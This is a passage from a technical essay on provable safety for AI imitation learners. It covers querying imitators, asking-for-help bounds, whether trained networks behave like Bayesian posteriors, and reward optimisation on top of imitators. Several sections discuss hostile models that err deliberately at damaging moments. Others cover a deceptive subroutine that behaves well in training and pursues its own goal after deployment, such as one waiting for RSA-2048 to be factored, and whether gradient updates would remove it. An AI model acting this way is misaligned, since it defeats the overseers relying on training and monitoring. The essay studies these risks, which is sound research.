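In the experiment, t²s is about 2 × 10⁵⁹, so q must be below exp(−6 × 10¹⁹). The demonstrator's least likely single step has a probability of 1/1,296 (a request from one of the two rarer clients, followed by her least likely recommendation), so every possible 32,768-step history has a probability of at least about exp(−235,000), far above that threshold. The theorem therefore does not limit any event with positive probability under the demonstrator.

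The bound can be useless even for a small class of models. With two actions, three equally weighted models, an α of 0.01 and fifty replies, s is about 170 million, and the event theorem applies only if q is below about 10⁻³²⁵². Each factor 1 + θ is at most 2, so p ≤ 2⁵⁰ · q also holds, and this simpler bound is informative for any q below about 10⁻¹⁵.

The theorem about the top set gives a much stronger guarantee. In the travel agency, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the true policy stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 99.9999994 per cent. As long as it does, the one-step inequality ensures that the imitator assigns a probability of exactly zero to anything the demonstrator never does. So the imitator is practically certain never to send the client who insists on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one, no matter how many requests it handles. This guarantee doesn't depend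 on the query theorem or the constant s.

The same inequality gives a useful bound for actions that the demonstrator takes very rarely, if one assumes a little more about her. Suppose that in every possible history, her probability of leaking confidential prices in the next reply is at most ε. The imitator's probability is then at most 2ε per reply, so over t replies

probability of a leak ≤ 2tε + α/w

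With ε at 10⁻¹² and 10,000 replies, the first term is 2 × 10⁻⁸, only twice the corresponding limit for the representative herself. The assumption is demanding because it covers histories she would never have reached on her own, including ones in which a client is trying to trick her. It also doesn't help with events like the twenty discounts, where each action is ordinary on its own. The event theorem does cover those events, which is largely why it is so weak.

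Christiano asked in the comments on the post whether a better theorem could limit the imitator's probability of causing a catastrophe to 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, for a small ε. Cohen expected so but had not proved it, and was 75 per cent confident that the gap came from the proof technique and not the algorithm. In the discount example, the imitator itself is 3,300 times as likely as the representative to cause the event, which suggests that such a theorem would need extra conditions, such as an initial training period.

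A proportional guarantee does exist for a simpler problem. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k finished models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. (This s is a number of models, not the constant above.) Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it stops and returns nothing. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. If that average is one in a billion and R is 10, the limit is one in a hundred million, even if the other models are malicious.

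Like the minimum rule, this algorithm lets through mainly outputs to which several models assign high probability. Its guarantee is much tighter partly because it covers one output at a time, so no factors multiply over a long correspondence. The algorithm also has no demonstrator to learn from, and it needs some of the models to be safe from the start. When the safe models seldom assign high probability to the same outputs, it often returns nothing. Experiments suggest that the likely outputs of ordinary language models may overlap very little.

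Building Cohen's imitator still requires choosing α without knowing w, the true policy's prior weight. A designer who believes w is one in a million might set α to 10⁻⁹, which should keep the true policy in the top set with 99.9 per cent probability. If w is really 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee is vacuous, and the designer has no theorem for detecting the mistake. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating w, which depends entirely on the prior. Finding the top set is another obstacle, since Bengio and colleagues consider it much harder to approximate than the posterior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the posterior altogether by having the learner ask for help in unfamiliar situations. This relies on the assumption that what the learner learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

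## How many questions the cautious imitator must ask

Cohen and colleagues prove that their imitator questions the demonstrator less and less often, but their upper bound on its questions can grow with the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true policy. A better proof might lower that power, but in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave a counting argument that any algorithm must, in the worst case, ask a number of questions at least proportional to 1/w.

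### One model against the rest

Suppose the sales representative always gives the same reply to the same history, and the imitator has a million equally weighted models of her, one of which is correct. The imitator faces a million decisions, and a wrong reply to any of them could be catastrophic. At each decision, all the models but one predict the same reply. At 999,999 of the decisions, the exception is an incorrect model, a different one each time. At the remaining decision, the exception is the correct model, and all the others predict a catastrophic reply.

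The imitator cannot tell which decision is the special one. Each time it follows the majority without asking, it takes a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, it has to ask about roughly 99 per cent of the decisions until the special one arrives. The representative's answer then rules out all the bad models at once. On average this happens halfway through, after about half a million questions. Cohen replied that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because bad models drop out along the way, but agreed with the conclusion.

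If each answer had refuted half of the remaining models, twenty questions would have been enough. Foster's guarantee for log-loss training also depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. The cautious imitator needs far more questions because a single error matters so much. A learner that always followed the majority would be wrong only once in a million decisions, an excellent average, but that one error would be the catastrophe. Christiano guesses that a correct model of a person has a prior weight w of 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. If the number of questions grew with the logarithm of 1/w, it would be about 10¹⁴, while 1/w itself is a number with 30 trillion digits.

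Halving the list each time is not enough either if the list is infinite. In an example from *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), a learner sorts numbers between 0 and 1 into two groups separated by an unknown boundary, and it can pay an expert for the right answer. An adversary always presents the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the boundary. Each answer halves that interval, but the halving can go on forever, so at every step the learner must either pay or guess with even odds. With only a million possible boundaries, this would end after about twenty steps.

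Cohen called Christiano's example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. He argued that an ordinary observation, such as a newly typed paragraph, would contradict at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true one. As long as this continues, the number of questions grows only logarithmically. It stops continuing once the only wrong models left are *hostile* ones, which err deliberately and only when the error would do damage. Christiano agreed that the number of questions would grow logarithmically for a while, but pointed out that a theorem also has to cover what happens afterwards.

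### A rule that asks in two phases

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a rule whose cost depends on how much of the prior weight belongs to hostile models. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and models that each predict one of them with certainty. The designer must know two numbers:

- δ, a lower bound on the prior weight of the true model. The imitator discards every model with a lower weight at the start.
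- ε, an upper bound on the total prior weight of the hostile models.

At each step, the imitator considers only the models consistent with every answer so far. Let p₀ be the total prior weight of those that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1. The imitator chooses 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts 1. It chooses 1 if p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts 0. Otherwise it asks.

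Cohen explained that this should be safe because the hostile models can add at most ε to either side, so an action that leads by more than ε would still lead if they were all removed. The imitator therefore does what it would have done with only harmless models on its list.

In the first phase, the surviving models have a total weight much larger than ε. The imitator asks only when the weights of the two sides are within ε of each other, so each answer eliminates nearly half of the surviving weight. About log₂(1/ε) questions bring the total down to around ε.

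In the second phase, a lead of more than ε is rare or impossible, so the imitator has to ask almost every time the survivors disagree. An answer may now refute only one model. But each model weighs at least δ, so a total weight of around ε can contain only about ε/δ models. The number of questions over both phases is therefore of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the first phase takes about 10 questions and the second at most about 2,000. In Christiano's example, every wrong model is hostile, so ε is almost 1, ε/δ is almost a million, and the rule saves no questions.

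Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators whose choices vary, a hostile model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting something outright false, and Christiano expected the number to be of order ε²/δ², which would be a million in the 2,000-question example. Cohen was less confident that the result would extend so easily, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

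The rule also makes the imitator match the demonstrator less closely. If harmless but mistaken models have a large enough lead, the imitator acts against the true model without asking, and it may never discover the error. Kosoy assumed that any predictor built only from harmless models is safe, but pointed out in another comment that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless model, as with the representative's twenty successive discounts.

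### How large the ratio might be

Christiano thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. Asking that many questions at one per second would take about 4 × 10²² years. Christiano also said the rule might multiply the computation needed for each decision by the same ratio.

The estimate comes from program lengths. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit, a hostile model that is 100 bits shorter than the true one starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the true model's weight. If the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one ten-billionth of their length, and Christiano saw no reason to expect the two lengths to match that closely.

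Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than a hostile one. A hostile model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also compute when to deviate, so removing the second part should leave a shorter program that is always right. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, much as a compressed file is smaller than its contents.

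Cohen also objected that a large total weight does not necessarily mean many questions, because a single hostile model with a thousand times the true model's weight still takes only one question to refute. Christiano answered that if one hostile model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, padding it with up to 100 arbitrary bits gives about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are at most as long as the true one. But variants that differ only in meaningless padding would all make the same false prediction at the same time, so one answer would refute them all. The variants would force more questions only if the extra bits changed when each one errs, which is possible because 100 bits are more than enough to specify a time.

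The number of questions therefore depends on whether hostile models would spread out their errors. Cohen thought many would not, because some moments offer much more influence over the world than others, and models would choose the same moments. Spreading out would help hostile models as a group by exhausting the demonstrator's patience, but the model that errs first gains nothing from that. Christiano replied that a model benefits from an error only if the imitator acts on it without asking. If so many models err at the most attractive moment that the imitator is almost certain to ask, a competent model would do better to err when fewer others do.

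Christiano then argued that if people will answer a billion questions and the imitator has a billion competent hostile models, the damage should be at least what a model could do at the billionth-best opportunity. Otherwise, some model could have done more damage by acting at a better one. Cohen objected that this gets the order of events wrong, because the models make their predictions first and the imitator then asks whenever one in its top set disagrees. A hostile model could benefit only if a billion others had already triggered questions and been discredited, and the operators had then raised α, the threshold for the top set, to get fewer questions.

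Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, asked why such models could not cooperate by all predicting perfectly until the true model dropped out of the top set and then erring together. Cohen answered that with a small enough α, the true model would almost certainly never drop out. This seems a good answer, but a small α also means the imitator must ask more questions.

Cohen's argument that the imitator would need to ask few questions depends on how hostile models would behave, which the theorems do not cover. Christiano wanted someone to formalise the argument. Cohen agreed, but feared the only way might be to write the informal argument in mathematical notation "and name it Assumption 2". Without such an assumption, a designer has to plan for Christiano's worst case. Christiano also suspected that the number of questions must grow at least as fast as 1/x to keep the probability of a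 catastrophe within a factor of 1 + x of the demonstrator's. Cohen doubted that anything better was possible, but neither had a proof.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior over models. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who follows a fixed policy. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, but the learner never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities over T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. The learner's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus the learner's.

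They first prove that, in general, no learner can keep its regret small while asking rarely. If the share of steps on which it asks tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and the learner can't work out which is safe from what it knows about other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Even if a wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, taking about 450,000 of them reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe to one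 in 77,000. As in Christiano's example, the learner has to discover many independent facts and needs a separate question for each.

A positive result needs two assumptions. The first, *local generalization*, is that copying what the mentor did in another situation adds risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second limits the class of policies that the mentor's policy comes from. The class can have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which roughly means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an adversary picks the situations. Or it can have a finite *VC dimension*, which limits how many situations the policies can sort into two groups in every possible way, but then the situations must also contain some randomness. Either way, the learner must know a class that contains the mentor's policy, so this result needs realizability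 too.

The learner keeps a weighted list of policies and usually follows one of them. It asks the mentor for help at random times and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action. The weights keep wrong actions infrequent, and the distance check limits the risk of each one.

In their 2025 paper on irreversible environments, Plaut and colleagues extend this to a learner that must also earn reward. Because the learner never observes the risks, the same run satisfies the safety bound for every pattern of risks consistent with local generalization. In the proof, they can therefore choose risks that represent the learner ending up in worse states than the mentor would. The learner's total reward over T steps thus falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the bound on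 its regret for catastrophes.

The rates depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the 2024 paper limits regret to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The 2025 paper limits regret for catastrophes to T^(−1/(2n+2)) and questions to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, this gives:

| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Regret, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
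|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 970,000 | 0.93 | 930,000 |

With 100 dimensions, the theorems don't rule out a learner that asks at more than nine steps out of ten and is still likely to cause a catastrophe. Even with ten dimensions, reducing the 2024 regret term to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps. Describing a client's email surely takes more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the learner has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. They suggest that starting with a set of recordings could considerably reduce the number of questions.

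The learner also needs a perfect measure of distance between inputs. Two emails that differ by one letter in the client's address may call for different price lists, so the measure would have to put them far apart. Plaut and colleagues compare this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

### Bounds that keep the Bayesian posterior

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies a learner that maximises a known reward in one of N possible environments, each with finitely many states. Some states are *traps*, from which the learner can never recover what it has lost. An advisor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. The learner takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. This rule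 resembles the minimum rule of Cohen's imitator.

Kosoy bounds both the number of times the learner hands over to the advisor and its shortfall in reward. The shortfall is relative to the best possible policy, so the learner can end up doing better than its advisor. If T is the effective horizon, then, leaving out logarithms and other factors,

average shortfall per step ≤ N^(3/2) / T^(1/4)

number of handovers ≤ N^(3/2) · T^(1/4)

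The limit on handovers holds with high probability once T is large enough. With a thousand hypotheses, the first bound is informative only for horizons longer than about 10¹⁸ steps. Since each hypothesis has a prior weight w of 1/N, the limit on handovers again grows with a power of 1/w.

Bengio and colleagues prove upper bounds on the true probability that a proposed action does harm, so that a system can reject an action when the bound is too high. They don't bound regret or the number of questions. If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the system can multiply each theory's posterior weight by the harm it predicts and pick the theory with the largest product. After enough data, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

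When the data are not independent and α is small enough, the most pessimistic theory in the top set almost certainly predicts at least the true probability of harm at every step. Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that covers the whole list of theories. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and its predicted probability of harm, divided by the true theory's prior weight times the accepted chance of failure. With a prior weight of one in a million and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the division multiplies that product by 100 million, so the bound will often exceed 1 and exclude no probability of harm.

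None of these results limits how many harmless actions the system rejects. The data may never contradict a theory that wrongly predicts harm, so the theory can stay in the top set and block harmless actions for ever. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

### Whether waiting is safe

All of these methods assume that an agent does no harm by not acting on its own. For the two-phase rule, Kosoy explicitly assumed that asking instead of acting cannot make safe behaviour unsafe, and added that people should question this assumption. In Cohen's imitator, in delegative learning and in the work of Plaut and colleagues, the person's choice takes effect in the same step as the question, so nothing changes while the person thinks. In the slot-machine experiment of Bengio and colleagues, the episode ends if the system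 rejects every action. But a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres in a second, and an imitator that stopped steering to wait for an answer would probably crash.

A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the learner abstains in unfamiliar situations instead of asking. Its average regret tends to zero if the situations are independent samples from a fixed distribution. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner cannot explore safely, and its total regret grows in proportion to time. This method depends even more on inaction being harmless, because no one acts in the learner's place when it abstains.

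The essay *human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a way to avoid the delay. Whenever a system needs human feedback, it would consult a person with only a very small probability, such as 0.001 per cent. In every case, it would predict what the person would say if consulted and act on that prediction immediately. The real answer can then arrive long after the decision, and one person could oversee thousands of machines. However, the scheme removes the cautious imitator's protection, because that imitator asks exactly when it does not trust its own predictions.

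Christiano also worried that many aligned systems might stop at the same time. Suppose copies of the representative's imitator answer 10,000 emails a day and ask about 1 per cent of them. She can probably deal with 100 questions a day. If the company then has a security breach unlike anything in the training data, all the copies may ask about every email, and she would need a hundred days to answer one day's questions. A hostile model could cause the same problem deliberately, because it can choose when to force a question. If all the copies share the same models, they will all stop together. The company would lose sales, but if the imitators ran power grids or hospitals, the stoppage itself could be catastrophic.

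Kosoy replied that such systems don't need to start out in charge of trillions of robots. The first could be a single AI project that researches how to organise the world and also works on this problem. A research project could presumably wait for answers.

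## Whether the Bayesian guarantees carry over to trained neural networks

Nobody can run Cohen's querying imitator on a set of models large enough to include a person. In practice, the software company would train a neural network on the representative's mailbox. The guarantees for the querying imitator rely on four things that such a network may lack:

- *An explicit set of models.* A trained network has a single setting of its weights and no list of alternatives.
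- *Posterior weights.* A network gives probabilities for the representative's replies, but not for rival theories about her.
- *A minimum over plausible models.* A network gives only one probability per action.
- *Updating that never stops.* Companies usually freeze a network's weights before using it, after which it can learn only from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once.

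The guarantees might still carry over if networks do something equivalent without an explicit list. Researchers have looked for Bayesian inference in both the training process and the way trained models learn from context.

### Whether training draws from a posterior

Networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small random batches of data. Early theory suggested a link with Bayesian inference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) points out that SGD with a constant step size first moves towards the best weights and then bounces around near them. With suitable settings, the weights it visits approximate samples from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives an idealised condition for sampling the posterior itself: the noise from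 the random batches must be equally strong in every direction and must not change during training.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained networks with Bayesian sampling by experiment. They trained a small network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images, and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. Bayesian sampling would mean choosing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. That would take far too long, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide networks closely resemble.

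There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling. The two probabilities for a given labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size.

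Those smaller differences matter for rare events, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of their size. About 2.3 per cent of the SGD runs ended in labellings that never appeared in a million draws from the posterior. Those draws contained at most about 1,300 different labellings, so at most about 1,300 can have appeared exactly once. Turing's estimate divides that number by the number of draws, which gives all the missing labellings a total posterior probability of at most about 0.13 per cent. SGD therefore produced such labellings at least 17 times as often as the posterior would have. Some of this gap may come from the Gaussian-process approximation. A million runs also can't show how the two methods compare for outcomes with a probability of one in a billion.

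### How finished models learn from their context

A language model with frozen weights can still learn from examples in its prompt. Suppose the company shows it fifty of the representative's replies, and it gives a 30 per cent chance that the next reply contains a discount. The model then generates the next ten replies itself and predicts the one after those. Averaged over all the replies it might generate, the chance of a discount should still be 30 per cent, because the generated replies contain no new information about the representative. This is the *martingale property*, and every Bayesian learner has it when the order of the examples doesn't matter.

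Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for Bayesian behaviour in models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin flips and let it continue the sequence. Most models passed over 25 further flips, though GPT-4 often did not, and there were many more failures over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues note that a 1 per cent chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step becomes a 22 per cent chance of at least one departure over 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance over 100.

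Those models are several generations old, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' theorem more closely. But later tests still find departures. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. The models' probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing a model a few of its own separately generated answers beforehand reduced the drift but did not always make its confidence more accurate. On one set of commonsense questions, the average gap between Llama-3.1-8B's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

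Extended reasoning can introduce a different error. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used a second model to rate a language model's stated belief at the start and end of its reasoning, on questions such as forecasts and whether a conference should accept a paper. A Bayesian's initial belief would not predict the direction of the later change. The initial beliefs of models from several companies did predict it, because reasoning tended to strengthen them. On questions whose answers later became known, a stronger tendency to reinforce the initial belief was associated with less accurate beliefs.

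The most favourable results come from tests that let the model calculate. For *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes, laboratory experiments and the probabilities connecting them, so that no model could have seen the problem before. They gave each model prior probabilities and experimental results, then compared its updated beliefs with the correct posterior. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Current reasoning models computed the simpler posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten experimental results. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct posterior even on problems with no exact formula.

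An AI agent could perhaps use this ability to run the cautious imitator explicitly, by writing down rival models of the representative, calculating their posterior weights, and asking her when the top models disagree. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the protein classes and the prior. In their other test, a game of twenty questions about animals, the model had to keep and revise its own short list of candidates, and any animal missing from the list had a probability of zero. An agent's list of theories about a person would also have gaps, and the theorems require the true policy to be on the list from the start. Filbry and colleagues also raised every probability below one in a million to that level before scoring, so their test would not detect errors in smaller probabilities.

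### Why a good average does not provide the minimum

Even a network that matched the Bayesian prediction perfectly would not show how much the plausible models disagree, because that prediction is an average over them. Suppose the network gives a discount a probability of one half. Two plausible models of the representative could each give it one half, in which case a learner using the minimum rule would never ask her. The same output could also come from one model that gives the discount a probability of one and another that gives it zero. The minimum probabilities of giving and refusing the discount would then both be zero, and the learner would always ask.

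In principle, longer predictions can reveal the disagreement. Suppose the network generates a hundred of the representative's decisions in a row. If both models give a discount a probability of one half, about half the decisions will be discounts. If the two models are certain and opposed, each sequence will be all discounts or none. Falck and colleagues describe how to recover the spread of a network's posterior from such sequences, but the method depends on the martingale property, which the networks they tested violated most often on long sequences. The method is also likely to miss rare models, because a model with a posterior weight of one in a million would determine only about one generated sequence in a million.

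Small errors in the average are a further problem. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the examples in a prompt changes their predictions even when the order carries no information. They propose measuring how much this departure increases log loss. After 256 binary examples, Qwen2.5-14B's log loss was only 0.011 bits higher than that of the exact Bayesian predictor. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) similarly splits a model's average error into the part due to its distance from the Bayesian predictor and the part that no predictor could avoid with so few examples.

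This is a very good result for prediction, but a forward KL of 0.011 bits (0.0076 nats) still allows the model to do something about once in 130 cases that the Bayesian predictor would almost never do. The forward KL bounds on rare catastrophes have the same limitation. Chlon and colleagues also mixed 1 per cent of uniform guessing into the model's predictions before scoring them, so that no outcome could produce an infinite loss. With two possible outcomes, each then has a probability of at least 0.5 per cent. This floor barely affects log loss, but the minimum rule is meant to reduce the probability of some actions to zero.

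### One best hypothesis

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compared searching for a good network to finding the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. He expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, rather than many at once. Cohen pointed out that such a learner loses the logarithmic error bound that comes from averaging over all models. Its total error can grow in proportion to one over the true model's prior weight, because each new top-ranked model may make one mistake before another replaces it.

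Foster's guarantee for log-loss training also concerns a single best-fitting candidate, so Christiano's comparison does not undermine it. However, an imitator with only one hypothesis cannot use disagreement between hypotheses to decide when to query the demonstrator.

Hubinger went further, writing that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from perfect Bayesian inference. He expected this to remain true however much computing power became available, because a developer could always get more from it by running SGD than by attempting true Bayesian inference. SGD is a local search that improves one network step by step, and he saw no easy way to turn it into a method that keeps the best N models and acts only when they agree.

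Kosoy thought the contrast too sharp, arguing that any learning algorithm that works well must approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs few examples relative to some rich prior. Kosoy added that one could run SGD from several random starting points to obtain several plausible models. The results of Mingard and colleagues support Kosoy's view for typical outcomes. However, Hubinger worries about the worst case, and the gap they found for rarer labellings suggests that the approximation is less accurate in that case.

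### Ensembles as a substitute for the posterior

Kosoy's suggestion amounts to an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If the networks disagree about an action, the system refers the decision to a person. Roboticists already use this idea. In EnsembleDAgger, which Kunal Menda and colleagues published in 2019, an expert takes over when the networks' proposed actions vary too much or differ too much from the expert's. ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, also hands over control when the robot seems likely to fail at its task, and is designed to limit how often it interrupts its supervisor. Such methods can save a supervisor effort on tasks like inserting a peg into a hole, where failures are common enough to count and a failed attempt does little harm.

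In their paper on reward-maximising policies, Cohen and colleagues say that an ensemble may be a step toward approximating the top set. But where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it "covers all the relevant modes of the posterior". They consider it an open question how to approximate their imitator with a practical amount of computation.

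The one-step inequality for Cohen's imitator would still hold for an ensemble with no member that matches the representative exactly if, for every possible reply, at least one member gave it no more probability than she does. Whether this happens depends on how independent the members' errors are. Suppose each of five networks has a 1 per cent chance of greatly overestimating the probability of a leak in some new kind of situation. All five will make this mistake together in one such situation out of ten billion if their errors are independent, but in one out of a hundred if they always err together.

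Hubinger expected the errors to be highly correlated because the networks come from the same training process. He cited evidence that very large networks vary little between training runs, and expected them to vary even less as they grow. In Mingard's experiment, too, a few tens of labellings accounted for most of a million training runs.

Independent draws from the true posterior would not be enough either. In the travel-agency experiment, a model with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight halved the probability of one recommendation. An ensemble drawn from that posterior would need at least 12 million members to have a 95 per cent chance of including that model.

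It may be easier to search for the dissenter directly. Kosoy suggested training a second network for each prediction to make the opposite prediction, then comparing how quickly the two networks learn or how large their weights become. Before sending an unusual email, the company would check whether a network could fit the whole mailbox and still predict that the representative would never send that email. If this network could be trained almost as easily as the original, the system would ask her. This would require a training run for every doubtful decision, and no theorem connects ease of training with posterior weight in large networks.

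Kosoy also proposed using a very large number of artificial environments, all drawn from the same simplicity prior, to train a network to ask for help. If the real world resembled a draw from that prior, flawless performance in n environments would limit the failure rate to about 1/n. Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees what such a network would learn to pursue, and that a useful system would have access to information that distinguishes real use from training. It might, for example, behave well until someone factors RSA-2048, a number too large for testers to factor. Kosoy replied that training on purely artificial data would prevent the network from distinguishing training from real use. Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could learn from such data alone.

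### Whether a harmful subroutine could survive training

Hubinger's example belongs to a broader argument that he and colleagues made in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A network that predicts people well might simply simulate them. Or it might contain a goal-directed subroutine that imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal after deployment. The two networks would fit the training data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that the second kind *might* arise.

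Cohen and Hutter think it is implausible in an imitator. They point out that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learners, so the argument needs separate support for imitation, and they give two reasons to doubt it.

The first argument is that, to plan for deployment, the subroutine would need a model of the world in which it runs on a lasting computer, its outputs change its own parameters during training, and its later outputs affect people. Its job ends once the network has made one prediction. A model that stops at that prediction is simpler and explains everything the subroutine has observed, since it has never observed its outputs affecting the outside world. The imitator might need to know how networks are trained so that it can predict what people write about them, but this knowledge would not be enough for the subroutine to plan for deployment. The subroutine would also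 need a rule connecting its own possible choices to events in the outside world, and Cohen and Hutter argue that this connection always adds complexity.

This reasoning fits behaviour cloning on recordings, where every history comes from the demonstrator and the network's outputs never appear in its later inputs. It fits less well when the imitator's actions lead to the situations it learns from, as in adversarial imitation and DAgger. Cohen's own querying imitator also works with clients while it learns, so its inputs include its earlier emails and the clients' reactions to them. The training data in these systems would contain evidence that a subroutine's outputs matter. Cohen and Hutter also don't estimate how much complexity the connection adds. If it took 20 extra bits of program, a prior that halves with each bit would make the harmful version about a million times less likely than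 the simpler one. That is reassuring about a typical network, but still far from the guarantees that a one-in-a-billion catastrophe would require.

The second reason is that training should gradually remove the subroutine. Cohen and Hutter argue that, during training, the subroutine is useful only for approving the output of the part that does the imitating, and a constant "yes" would do this equally well. Gradient updates should therefore replace the subroutine with that constant and put its parameters to better use. If the subroutine and the imitating part share parameters, the updates should favour imitation at the subroutine's expense. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to identify both pictures and music, which will get worse at identifying music if its training continues with pictures only.

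The weak point is the size of the updates. Suppose the approval is a gate with value σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that multiplies the imitating part's output, and the subroutine affects the network's output only by setting z. The updates that reach the subroutine are then proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). This factor falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20, where the gate is almost completely open. A subroutine that always approves with high confidence would therefore receive almost no correction through the gate. Cohen and Hutter consider an update of exactly zero highly unlikely, but the subroutine could survive a finite training run if the updates were tiny. Other parts of training might still erode it. For example, many training methods shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would gradually weaken parts of the network that do nothing to reduce the loss.

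The network's structure and the details of training determine which effect is stronger. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their second reason is "not a knockdown argument" and that reusing the same weights in different parts of a network complicates it. They put much more trust in arguments that don't depend on the architecture, because nobody knows exactly what future AI systems will look like.

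## What happens when a reward is optimised on top of an imitator

Even a faithful imitator with no harmful subroutine would sell only about as well as the representative. A company that wanted more orders would probably use the imitator as a base policy and train it further with a reward, plus a penalty for moving too far from the base. How much safety the penalty preserves depends on how it measures distance and how well the base policy copies the representative.

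### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual objective is the average reward minus β times KL(new policy‖base policy). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact solution:

new(y) = base(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an output, such as a reply or a whole correspondence, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. An output that the base policy never produces keeps a probability of zero. Every other output becomes more or less probable according to its reward, and a small β greatly magnifies the differences.

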